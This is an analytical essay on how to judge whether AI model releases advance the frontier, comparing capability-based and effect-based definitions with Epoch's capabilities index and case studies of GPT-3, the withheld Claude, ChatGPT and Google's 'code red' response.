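# When AI releases provoke competitors: cases where the reaction did not match the capability gain

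## Two definitions of advancing the frontier, and how to test them

Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them release new models several times a year, and the others learn from each release something about what is technically possible, what customers want and how much time they have. This competition concerns people who worry about the risks of AI, because a company that fears falling behind may spend less time testing a system before selling it. So after almost every important release, people ask whether it advanced the frontier, meaning the highest level of AI capability reached so far.

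A release advances the frontier under the capability-based definition if it can do more than the best earlier system, and under the effect-based definition if it makes competitors develop AI faster than they otherwise would have. Anybody with access to both systems can test the first definition by comparing them. The second is harder to test because it requires knowing what would have happened without the release, which nobody can observe.

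The choice of definition matters most to a developer that wants to build advanced AI without speeding up a race. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so a safety-minded company has to work near the frontier but must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. It uses the effect definition to explain why Anthropic did not publish most of its capabilities research, which was to avoid raising the rate of progress. It uses the capability definition to explain why Anthropic began to deploy Claude, which it had held back in 2022, once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

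A company could turn either definition into a rule. "Release nothing better than the best public model" is easy to check before a launch, but it permits a product built on an ordinary model even if that product makes every rival speed up, and it forbids a stronger model that would surprise nobody. "Release nothing that speeds up rivals" addresses the actual worry, but the company has to forecast other people's behaviour, and it can excuse a release by saying that rivals "would have done it anyway", which is hard to refute. The excuse may be true where several well-funded firms already work as fast as they can, since one more release adds little pressure there. Still, it requires a lot of confidence about what would have happened without the release, and some effects appear late or leave no evidence, such as when an investor backs a fourth company because the third one did well.

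Crossing the size of the gain with the size of the response gives four combinations.

| Capability gain | Competitive response | Capability-based definition | Effect-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Advances the frontier | Probably advances it |
| Large | Small | Advances the frontier | Probably does not |
| Small | Large | Barely advances it, or not at all | Probably advances it |
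| Small | Small | Barely advances it, or not at all | Probably does not |

The definitions give different results when a release brings a large capability gain but a small competitive response, or the reverse. The "probably" is needed because a competitive response is anything rivals do in reaction to a release, and they can do a lot without developing AI any faster.

### Measuring the gain

Whether a release advances the frontier depends on which systems it is compared with. The public frontier includes only systems that outsiders can use or test, while the private frontier also includes unreleased ones. Suppose a company releases a model that beats everything on the market, but two rivals already have unreleased models that are just as strong. The release advances the public frontier but not the private one. The rivals learn almost nothing about what is possible, though they may learn that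 they are about to lose customers.

Outsiders can seldom measure the private frontier. OpenAI offered a partial view late in 2026, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #197*), when it shared the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using the measure to help pace the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For most releases, the public frontier is the only workable baseline, but the private frontier can be used when later evidence shows what a rival already had.

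Testing also requires choosing a measure. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, is useful because everyone could see the scores on the day of release. But Epoch AI estimates that models reach the top of most benchmarks within one to three years, after which the scores no longer distinguish between them. A developer can also advertise whichever benchmark its model does best on.

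Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built an index to get round this. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the purpose is to follow capabilities over longer spans of time and to free other analyses from dependence on one benchmark. The ECI combines many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview, into one score per model. The underlying statistical model is short:

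$$\text{performance}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m-D_b]\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is a slope, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. When the slope is steep, a small increase in capability is enough to raise the expected score from near 0% to near 100%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which works because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that took benchmarks from both sets.

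Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025), so only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" published by the testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time.

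The index's trend also makes it useful for judging releases. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

A raw step in points is misleading, because records last for very different lengths of time. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and no later model has led for even a third as long, according to Epoch AI. A model that takes the record after a year ought to beat it by more than a model that takes it after a month. So the test is to compare a model's step over the previous record with the step that the trend implies for the time elapsed:

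$$\text{expected step}=\text{points per year}\times\frac{\text{days since the previous record}}{365}$$

GPT-5 scored 150.0 on 7 August 2025, beating the record of 147.5 that OpenAI's o3-pro had set 58 days before. The gain of 2.5 points was close to the 14 × 58 / 365, or 2.2 points, expected from the trend. GPT-5 Pro followed 61 days later and raised the record by 0.3 points, where the trend implied 2.3. Both releases advanced the frontier under a literal capability-based definition, but only GPT-5 kept pace with the trend.

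This test has weaknesses too. Over short gaps the expected step is tiny, so almost any record looks impressive. OpenAI's o3 beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.4 points after 16 days, four times the expected 0.6, but stood only about 1.3 points above the trend line. It therefore helps to check both the size of the step relative to the expected one and the distance from the trend line. The test is also somewhat circular, because Epoch fits the line through the record-setting models themselves, and a model that bends the line upward will look more ordinary against it.

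The rate is also open to dispute. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data from December 2021 to December 2025 and placed the change of pace in April 2024. It estimated 8.3 points a year before then (90% interval 6 to 11) and 15.5 after (13 to 18). If the verdict on a release depends on whether one picks 6 points a year or 8.3, the release is about on trend. The latest rate may already be too low. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), while extending the September trend line gives about 168. According to Zvi, in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score, which makes a single lucky measurement a less likely explanation.

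### What the index cannot settle

Epoch computes the ECI in retrospect. GPT-4's score draws partly on a mock mathematics exam for 2024–2025, which did not exist when OpenAI released the model in March 2023. Later, harder tests probably give a better picture of what a model could do, but rivals did not have those results at the time of release. They saw the developer's own table of scores, tried the product if they could get access, and heard from their customers. The index can therefore show how large a gain was, but explaining a rival's reaction requires evidence from the time about how large the gain looked.

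Old scores also change, because all scores are refitted together whenever a model or benchmark is added. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144.3 in an early edition and 147.1 in the September 2026 edition, a difference of 2.8 points, or about ten weeks of progress at the current trend. The order of models can change too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in one edition and trailed it by 153.1 to 153.3 in a later one. The 90% interval around a single score is also often 4 to 6 points wide. The interval for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3, which includes the score of GPT-5, the next model to hold the record. Gaps of a point or two between neighbouring models are therefore too small to rank them reliably.

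Some releases have no usable score. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results per model, which rules out demo-only releases, where the developer publishes a video, selected examples or its own figures but gives outsiders no access. The standard index starts in 2023, too late to include GPT-3. A specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its field. The score can also miss improvements in agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Much of an agent's performance can come from the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions, and a better scaffold doesn't change the model's score.

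Epoch is open about most of this. It runs its own evaluations to offset flattering numbers from developers, and it warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) do so more aggressively. Epoch calls the underlying method "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together". Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded and helped write the paper the index is based on, though Epoch owns and runs the index independently.

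*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection. It compares the ECI to IQ and argues that the equal spacing of the points comes from assumptions in the statistical model, so a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increment of ability as one from 85 to 100. The essay adds that people write benchmarks with current models in mind, which may partly explain the speed-up of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four metrics, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, and some of the others also had a break in trend. This is weaker evidence of a real speed-up if the same habit shaped the tests behind all four. The objection matters little when comparing two models released a few months apart, since the spacing can hardly change much over 2 or 3 points, but it matters more for any claim that a gain in 2026 was "as large as"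 one in 2023.

### Measuring the response

"Everyone panicked" is a common description of how an industry took a release, and it usually runs together four different things.

Publicity and share-price changes come first but are the weakest evidence, because they reflect what journalists and investors expected rather than what rivals did. Rivals' statements are slightly better evidence. However, executives have reasons to praise a competitor's product, such as seeking a bigger budget or a favour from government, and reasons to belittle it, and neither commits them to anything. Their companies' visible actions are stronger evidence because they are expensive. Rivals may move launch dates, reassign staff, raise spending, copy a product, cut prices or buy a company. Even then, the timing can be misleading, since a launch one week after a competitor's may have been planned for months.

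The fourth thing is the speed-up, meaning how much sooner rivals reach a given capability than they would have without the release. Only the speed-up bears directly on the effect-based definition. Observed events aren't enough to measure it, because we also have to estimate what would have happened without the release.

A competitor's release can lead a lab to launch a model earlier without speeding up its research. In a hypothetical case, a lab finishes a model in June and plans to launch it in September. After a competitor's release causes a stir, the lab launches in July instead. The public frontier moves two months early, and newspapers write about an accelerating race. But the lab's researchers had already reached that capability in June. Their next training run starts on the day it would have started anyway, and the next model arrives no sooner.

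Training had already finished, so those two months could only have been cut from safety testing and product development. A hurried launch can therefore be dangerous without speeding up AI progress, and it deserves criticism for that danger rather than as proof of faster progress.

Now suppose that the rival keeps its September date but doubles the budget for its next training run. Outsiders would see no change in July, but if the bigger run produces a model by the following March that the rival would otherwise have had that July, the speed-up is four months. This too holds only if the rival would not have doubled the budget anyway. Firms plan spending on that scale well ahead, so a firm that announces it the week after a competitor's release may have decided on it the year before.

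Without signs that money, computing power or people moved into research, the sensible estimate is that launching a product two months early has close to zero effect on the pace of research. A company with plenty of money was going to spend those two months on research anyway, and releasing one product early does not mean that every later model will also come out two months early. An early launch could still speed up research by bringing in revenue sooner, attracting investors and recruits, and letting other firms study the product sooner, and these effects could add up over several rounds.

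The ECI is too coarse to show a speed-up as a bend in the trend after a provocative release. Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the 2024 acceleration runs from March 2023 to August 2024, seventeen months that contain dozens of releases. Epoch points to reasoning models and reinforcement learning as the cause, without mentioning any one company's launch. A three-month speed-up would amount to 3.5 points, but the range in which Epoch expects the next record to fall extends roughly 3 to 5 points on either side of the trend line, so a speed-up of that size could go undetected for a long time. Better evidence would be a rival firm's schedule or budget from before the release, with a record of who changed it and why.

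## GPT-3 in 2020: a large gain and a slow visible response

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It is a language model, a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 has no standard ECI score, so any estimate of its lead has to rely on figures from the time, most of which come from OpenAI.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. That was about 117 times as many as GPT-2, OpenAI's model of the year before, which had 1.5 billion. It was also about ten times as many as the largest earlier dense model, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion. A dense model uses all its parameters on every piece of text and a sparse one uses only some of them, so parameter counts are a poor way to compare the two kinds.

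The extra size made few-shot learning work much better. In few-shot learning, a user types a few solved examples of a task into the model's input, and the model solves the next one by continuing the pattern, with no further training. Fine-tuning, the usual method until then, required thousands of training examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples and compared it with the best earlier systems, most of which were fine-tuned.

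| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks, average score) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with numbers) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 49.4% | 76.1% |

On TriviaQA, the earlier system could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 could use only what was stored in its parameters. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than chance. The arithmetic results were the most surprising. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, but the full model got 100% of the additions and 98.9% of the subtractions right. On three-digit problems, it got 80.2% of additions and 94.2% of subtractions right. The team searched the training text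 for the three-digit problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, so memorised answers can't explain much of the model's accuracy.

A bug had left some test questions from other benchmarks in the training data, including a sizeable minority of LAMBADA's. The team's analysis suggested that this barely affected the LAMBADA score.

GPT-3 was a single model with no special training for any of the benchmark tasks. Different specialised systems still beat it on many of them, some by a wide margin, so someone who followed the benchmarks could reasonably have called the results mixed. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who argued for building much larger models, complained in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that standard benchmarks did not capture most of the improvement. When a critic later put GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend in perplexity on one old test,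 Gwern replied that nobody had known which abilities would come with a given perplexity. Even the critic's figure is a large gain for one release, and GPT-3 clearly advanced the public frontier under the capability-based definition.

### Release and reception

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or publicity campaign. Gwern wrote at the time that it had drawn "remarkably little interest from researchers". Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that most readers had found it absurd to train a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 for moderately better scores. He is not a neutral source, since he had backed scaling and his story is better if the sceptics were embarrassed.

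GPT-3 drew attention when OpenAI gave a limited number of people access through an API, which lets outside programmers send text to the model and get its continuation back. According to Gwern, samples from the API had been impressing people for months by the end of 2020, and the paper had won a best-paper award. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, two months after the paper, which suggests that many observers first noticed the model when people could try it.

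Expert opinion had shifted by early 2021. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came only from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. But outsiders could see very little competitive response in 2020.

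### Did rivals disbelieve in scaling?

Gwern argued that Google and DeepMind (a London laboratory that Google's parent company owned) were silent because they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis. This is the idea that simple networks become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. Both could easily have paid to train a model like GPT-3. Gwern put the cost at about $5 million, and the computation at only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind had trained years earlier.

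In Gwern's view, Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, was too practical to spend heavily on an idea as speculative as scaling, and would scale up only what it could soon use in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to work out the components of intelligence one at a time, guided by neuroscience. OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind, so it could not win by DeepMind's method and bet on scaling instead. He therefore thought that few organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, and that an "arms race" was even less likely.

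People had good reasons to doubt that scaling would keep producing large gains. Brown and colleagues cite researchers who noticed that doubling the size of the best model had recently raised the LAMBADA score by only 1.5%, and concluded that adding ever more hardware and data was the wrong approach. Gwern himself had expected the returns from scaling to be diminishing by 100 billion parameters.

But the slow visible response may have had causes other than disbelief. Google may have seen no product that would justify the cost of running such a model. Large organisations also change direction slowly even when they accept the argument for doing so, as carmakers did with electric cars. Or a laboratory may have been building a large model without announcing it. Outsiders in 2020 could not have told these explanations apart.

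In 2021 Gwern judged that his forecast had held up. Rivals had imitated GPT-3 and caught up with it, but nobody had built a much bigger model, let alone repeated the hundredfold jump from GPT-2. He still blamed disbelief in scaling, but added that GPT-3 had reached the limit of what an ordinary industrial research budget could buy. Based on his estimate that GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, a model a hundred times larger would have cost around $500 million to train on the same amount of text. A company could believe firmly in scaling and still refuse to spend that on one experiment, which somewhat weakens his first explanation.

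### What rivals had built by 2022

DeepMind had a larger model than GPT-3 within about seven months of OpenAI's paper, but outsiders did not learn of it until a year later. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) presented Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3. The paper came out in December 2021, but its documentation dates the model to December 2020 and the collection of its web text to November 2020. DeepMind also declined to release Gopher to the public, so outsiders could not use it even after the paper came out.

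An early date does not prove that GPT-3 was the cause, because DeepMind could have started planning before May 2020, and no schedule or budget from that time is public. But GPT-3 certainly shaped how DeepMind built Gopher. The 7.1-billion-parameter version of Gopher has the same width, batch size, learning rate, and number of layers and attention heads as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Both laboratories also trained their largest model on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Rae and colleagues credit GPT-3 with achieving in practice the gains that earlier scaling research had predicted. GPT-3 probably also affected DeepMind's decision to build such a large model so soon.

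Gopher is also evidence against Gwern's account of DeepMind, which was out of date within months. He later accepted that DeepMind had moved towards scaling fairly quickly, judging by when work on Gopher seemed to have started, and thought Google Brain had perhaps taken longer.

The Korean internet company Naver was much clearer about its reasons. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, September 2021) presented HyperCLOVA as a Korean variant of GPT-3. The team reused GPT-3's architecture, chose model sizes that OpenAI had skipped, and set out to fix the shortage of Korean in GPT-3's training text, where it made up less than 0.02%. Their largest model had 82 billion parameters, and training it on 150 billion tokens took 13.4 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. HyperCLOVA advanced the frontier in Korean but not in general. Kim and colleagues also mention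 a Chinese team that had trained models of up to 13 billion parameters and was working on one of 207 billion.

Rae and colleagues list several other successors. Jurassic-1, from 2021, had 178 billion parameters, and its makers were presumably aiming to match GPT-3's 175 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG, announced the same year, had 530 billion, about three times as many as GPT-3, and was the closest anyone had come by then to repeating OpenAI's jump with a dense model. Google scaled up sparse models instead. Its GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters in total and outperformed GPT-3 across 29 language tasks, using a third of the training computation.

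By May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* could also cite Google's LaMDA, a conversational model, and PaLM, a large dense model. The paper describes DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritizing scaling. LaMDA is weaker evidence than PaLM because Google had published Meena, a large chatbot, a few months before GPT-3 and might have built a successor anyway.

Parameter counts became a worse measure of the response to GPT-3 during 2022, when DeepMind published research indicating that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Laboratories could now respond by using far more computation to train a model of the same size or smaller, which a parameter count would not show. The absence of another hundredfold jump in size is therefore not good evidence that rivals did not respond.

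Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them, including Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, had helped write the GPT-3 paper. They would have known what scaling could do even if OpenAI had published nothing. Working on GPT-3 may well have led them to start a competitor, but that would be an effect of building the model rather than releasing it. The release could still have helped them raise money, because the investors who put in $124 million in 2021 had by then seen what GPT-3 could do.

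### How the cut-off changes the verdict

On this evidence, DeepMind responded to GPT-3 out of public view, and almost everyone else responded late. Outsiders could see little response in 2020, but rivals were doing more than was visible.

In November 2020, six months after GPT-3 appeared, an observer would have found no rival model of comparable size and concluded that GPT-3 had not advanced the frontier under the effect-based definition. The Gopher paper later revealed that DeepMind was collecting web text for its model that same month, which changes the verdict for those six months from "no" to "probably, at one laboratory". Rivals' actions should count from when they took them, even if outsiders find out much later, so any early verdict has to remain provisional.

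At a two-year cut-off, in May 2022, competitors in several countries had clearly responded, but how much GPT-3 sped them up is still uncertain. The largest dense model had grown about elevenfold in roughly a year, from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG. Had that pace continued without GPT-3, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021. In that case, GPT-3 sped up its rivals by less than a year, and Gopher arrived only slightly earlier than it otherwise would have. But the pace might not have continued, because the returns appeared to be shrinking and influential researchers were advising against still larger models. If laboratories kept scaling because of GPT-3, the speed-up could easily have exceeded a year. This is more plausible for Naver, which set out to make a Korean GPT-3, than for DeepMind, which moved so fast that it may have been partly convinced already. The effect-based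 verdict at two years is "probably yes", with a speed-up of between a few months and more than a year.

A window extended to the end of 2022 includes ChatGPT, whose launch Gwern later called a "Sputnik moment" for the large technology companies. He described ChatGPT as a somewhat improved InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, with a more convenient interface. If the alarm over ChatGPT counts as an effect of GPT-3, then GPT-3 sped up competitors more than almost any other release. But OpenAI made several more decisions between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and rivals reacted to the resulting product. Crediting GPT-3 with that reaction would also mean crediting GPT-2 and the transformer, the network design underneath all these models, which Google's own researchers published in 2017.

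Two years is the most useful cut-off for judging how rivals responded to GPT-3. That was long enough for them to secure a budget, train a model and publish the result, and it ended before ChatGPT's release gave them a new reason to hurry.

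## ChatGPT and the unreleased Claude in 2022

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had finished training a chatbot called Claude but chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Rivals had responded to GPT-3 slowly and mostly in private, but within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch Google was moving staff to compete with it, even though ChatGPT could do little that OpenAI's existing models could not.

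Anthropic had about 50 employees at the time. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the new model was far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had seen. He knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and money, but he held it back for more safety testing because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In May 2024, Amodei suspected that he had been right but called it "not totally clear-cut". He compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

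Amodei sounded more confident on a February 2026 podcast that NDTV reported on. He said Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. Once another company had started the race, he said, Anthropic could release its own model, and "probably the world gained a few months". He also thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay.

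Both accounts come from the man who made the decision, and he gave them after it had become part of his company's reputation. The basic story is probably true, since Anthropic had already said in 2023 that it had held Claude back. But a company of 50 people might have struggled to run a free service for millions of users, which would have been a reason to wait regardless of its views on an AI race.

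It is also unclear how capable Claude was. It did not advance the public frontier in 2022, because outsiders could not use it. It may have advanced the private frontier, but the main evidence is how impressed Amodei and his staff were. OpenAI was also developing GPT-4 at around the same time.

### What was new in ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT from GPT-3.5, an improved successor to GPT-3. A model trained only to continue text is an unreliable assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages.

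First, people write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the reward model's prediction of which of two answers people will prefer is

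$$P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_B)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses in its capabilities index. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. The developer normally adds a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model, since otherwise training tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

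Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT, was several years old by 2022. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI until 2021, dates the company's first RLHF project to 2017 and its first with language models to 2019 (*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, 2023). OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT. Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's developers, said that ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT, and that his team added some conversations to the training data and adjusted the process a little (*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, MIT Technology Review, 2023).

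The fairest comparison for ChatGPT is with the GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI already sold to programmers through its API. One was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly. Another was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model and released a few days before ChatGPT. John Schulman, who helped lead the work on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review that the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in an interview with the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the API models were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference in the human feedback.

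These are insiders' statements rather than benchmark scores, but they are fairly credible because developers seldom have a reason to play down their most successful product.

However, the benchmarks of the time may have missed a real improvement. Fedus said the added conversations had helped a great deal. A commenter on Christiano's essay had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, in which a program tries to pass for a human, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another replied that text-davinci-003 was the right comparison, so some of the improvement had reached paying programmers a few days earlier. Christiano thought the step from 002 to 003 was real but modest.

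Benchmarks were also a poor measure of how well a chatbot would handle people trying to make it misbehave. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had struggled with this problem. Its chatbot BlenderBot 3, released in the summer of 2022, sometimes gave offensive or conspiratorial answers, and in the autumn the company withdrew the demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. ChatGPT also made many mistakes, but it was reliable enough to stay online.

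Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in January 2023 that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary" and used techniques that had been in development for years. *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* (Carpenter, 2023) noted that other researchers generally agreed. LeCun worked for a rival, but OpenAI's staff described the technology similarly.

Carpenter replied that putting the technology into a product people could use was an achievement in itself. Fortune reported that within a day of the launch, people were using ChatGPT to debug code, write recipes, do homework and draft a *Seinfeld* script. Most of them had never used the API and never would have. Christiano also gave much of the credit to easy public access and to training the model to talk directly to its user. He thought ChatGPT spread so fast because people had not noticed the progress since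 GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 had been.

ChatGPT's free chat page greatly increased what an ordinary person could do with AI, but not what the best system could do. Apart from some improvement in conversation, ChatGPT therefore barely advanced the frontier under the capability-based definition.

### Did rumours about Claude hasten the launch?

OpenAI did not expect much from ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, its president, predicted a single Twitter thread with 5,000 likes. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days.

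The launch is a little puzzling, since OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. They had staff update an unreleased chatbot based on an older model, which became ChatGPT thirteen days later. That November, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the *Atlantic* that the rival was Anthropic. Rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and managers told staff to launch one within weeks.

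Both reports say that fear of a competitor played a part, which would explain why OpenAI hurried out an older model. But both rely on unnamed insiders, possibly some of the same people. OpenAI also had reason to launch so that it could learn how people used a chatbot before it released GPT-4. The feared competitor may not have been Anthropic, since Meta had released a chatbot that summer and Google was testing another internally.

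Some people have suggested that OpenAI employees saw Claude or heard about a demonstration of it. One participant in an online discussion about Anthropic proposed that this was a substantial reason for developing ChatGPT, but put the chance at only about 30%. No public evidence shows that a demonstration had this effect. Amodei's 2026 account is compatible with the idea but offers only weak support for it. He said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models", which could easily refer to their own models.

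Fear of a rival, most likely Claude, probably led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT earlier. This had little effect on OpenAI's own research because the underlying model already existed. ChatGPT came out about three and a half months before GPT-4, so if OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, the public got a chatbot that much earlier. The larger effect was indirect, through what Google and others did next.

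If this account is right, a product that Anthropic withheld to avoid a race helped start one. The effect-based definition currently counts only releases, so it would miss this case. Another participant in the same discussion ranked a developer's options from least to most likely to speed up the field: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something competitors hear about, publicising it with demonstrations, and releasing it to customers. Anthropic aimed for complete secrecy, but competitors may have heard about its product.

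A company that keeps a model fully secret cannot earn trust by holding it back. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has studied "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that involve some loss for the sender and can therefore show that it is sincere. Perrigo reports that many people concerned about AI safety took the withholding of Claude as such a signal. But they first had to know that Claude existed, and anything Anthropic revealed early enough to earn their trust in 2022 could also have alarmed OpenAI.

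### Google's code red and the chatbots of early 2023

Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, summarised a *New York Times* report of 21 December about a "code red" at Google, the managers' term for an emergency that redirected work to address the threat from ChatGPT. Li's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* describes how Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build AI prototypes and products until a conference expected in May. Google's plans included image generators and a way for cloud customers to use its conversational model LaMDA.

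Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, held meetings about AI strategy in December. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reports that the two founders, who had stepped back in 2019, also met executives to discuss it. The clearest evidence that Google was reacting to ChatGPT is an internal memo that CNBC obtained around the end of January. In it, Google asked one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT*.

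Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, but opened it only to testers at first. The promotional clip contained a factual error, and Alphabet's share price fell. Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February, with a chatbot that ran on an unnamed OpenAI model. *Neuron Makers*, an unsigned online history of AI, reports that Microsoft confirmed in March that the model was GPT-4.

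Baidu, China's largest search company, confirmed in February 2023 that it was preparing a chatbot called Ernie Bot and presented it on 16 March. Anthropic launched Claude and Google opened Bard to the public that same month. The Decoder relayed reports that Google planned more than 20 AI products that year and wanted, within months, to add generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, to every service with over a billion users.

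Almost none of this required new research. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA. Anthropic had trained the first Claude before ChatGPT came out. Baidu had been building large language models for years, and GPT-4 was far enough along in early February for Microsoft to put it in a search engine. The chatbots of early 2023 mostly brought publicly available AI closer to what companies had already built privately.

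The code red may have slowed some of Google's research at first, because it moved researchers to product work. It also pulled in people who normally worked on preventing harm. Google was weighing this drawback, and according to Li it considered limiting some prototypes to 500,000 users. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, later called the competition between companies "a race to the bottom" and worried that they were releasing products before anyone fully understood how people would use or misuse them.

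Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI considered keeping publicity low to avoid encouraging a race. It decided against this, partly because ChatGPT's quiet launch had failed to prevent one. A rule against releases that speed up rivals would not have stopped OpenAI from launching ChatGPT in November 2022, because its own staff were betting on 100,000 users at most.

### Changes that lasted longer

ChatGPT could have sped up AI development only by changing what companies spent on research or how they organised it. Google's reorganisation is the best evidence that it did. In April 2023 the company merged Google Brain and DeepMind and put them to work on a new family of models, Gemini. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that Pichai, speaking at a conference in 2025, described both decisions as part of what Google did after ChatGPT. He said the launch had excited him because "the window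 had shifted".

A chief executive has reasons to remember a crisis as an opportunity, but the merger and Gemini were expensive and hard to reverse. Google already had PaLM and would surely have trained larger models without ChatGPT, though it is less clear that it would have merged two rival laboratories so soon.

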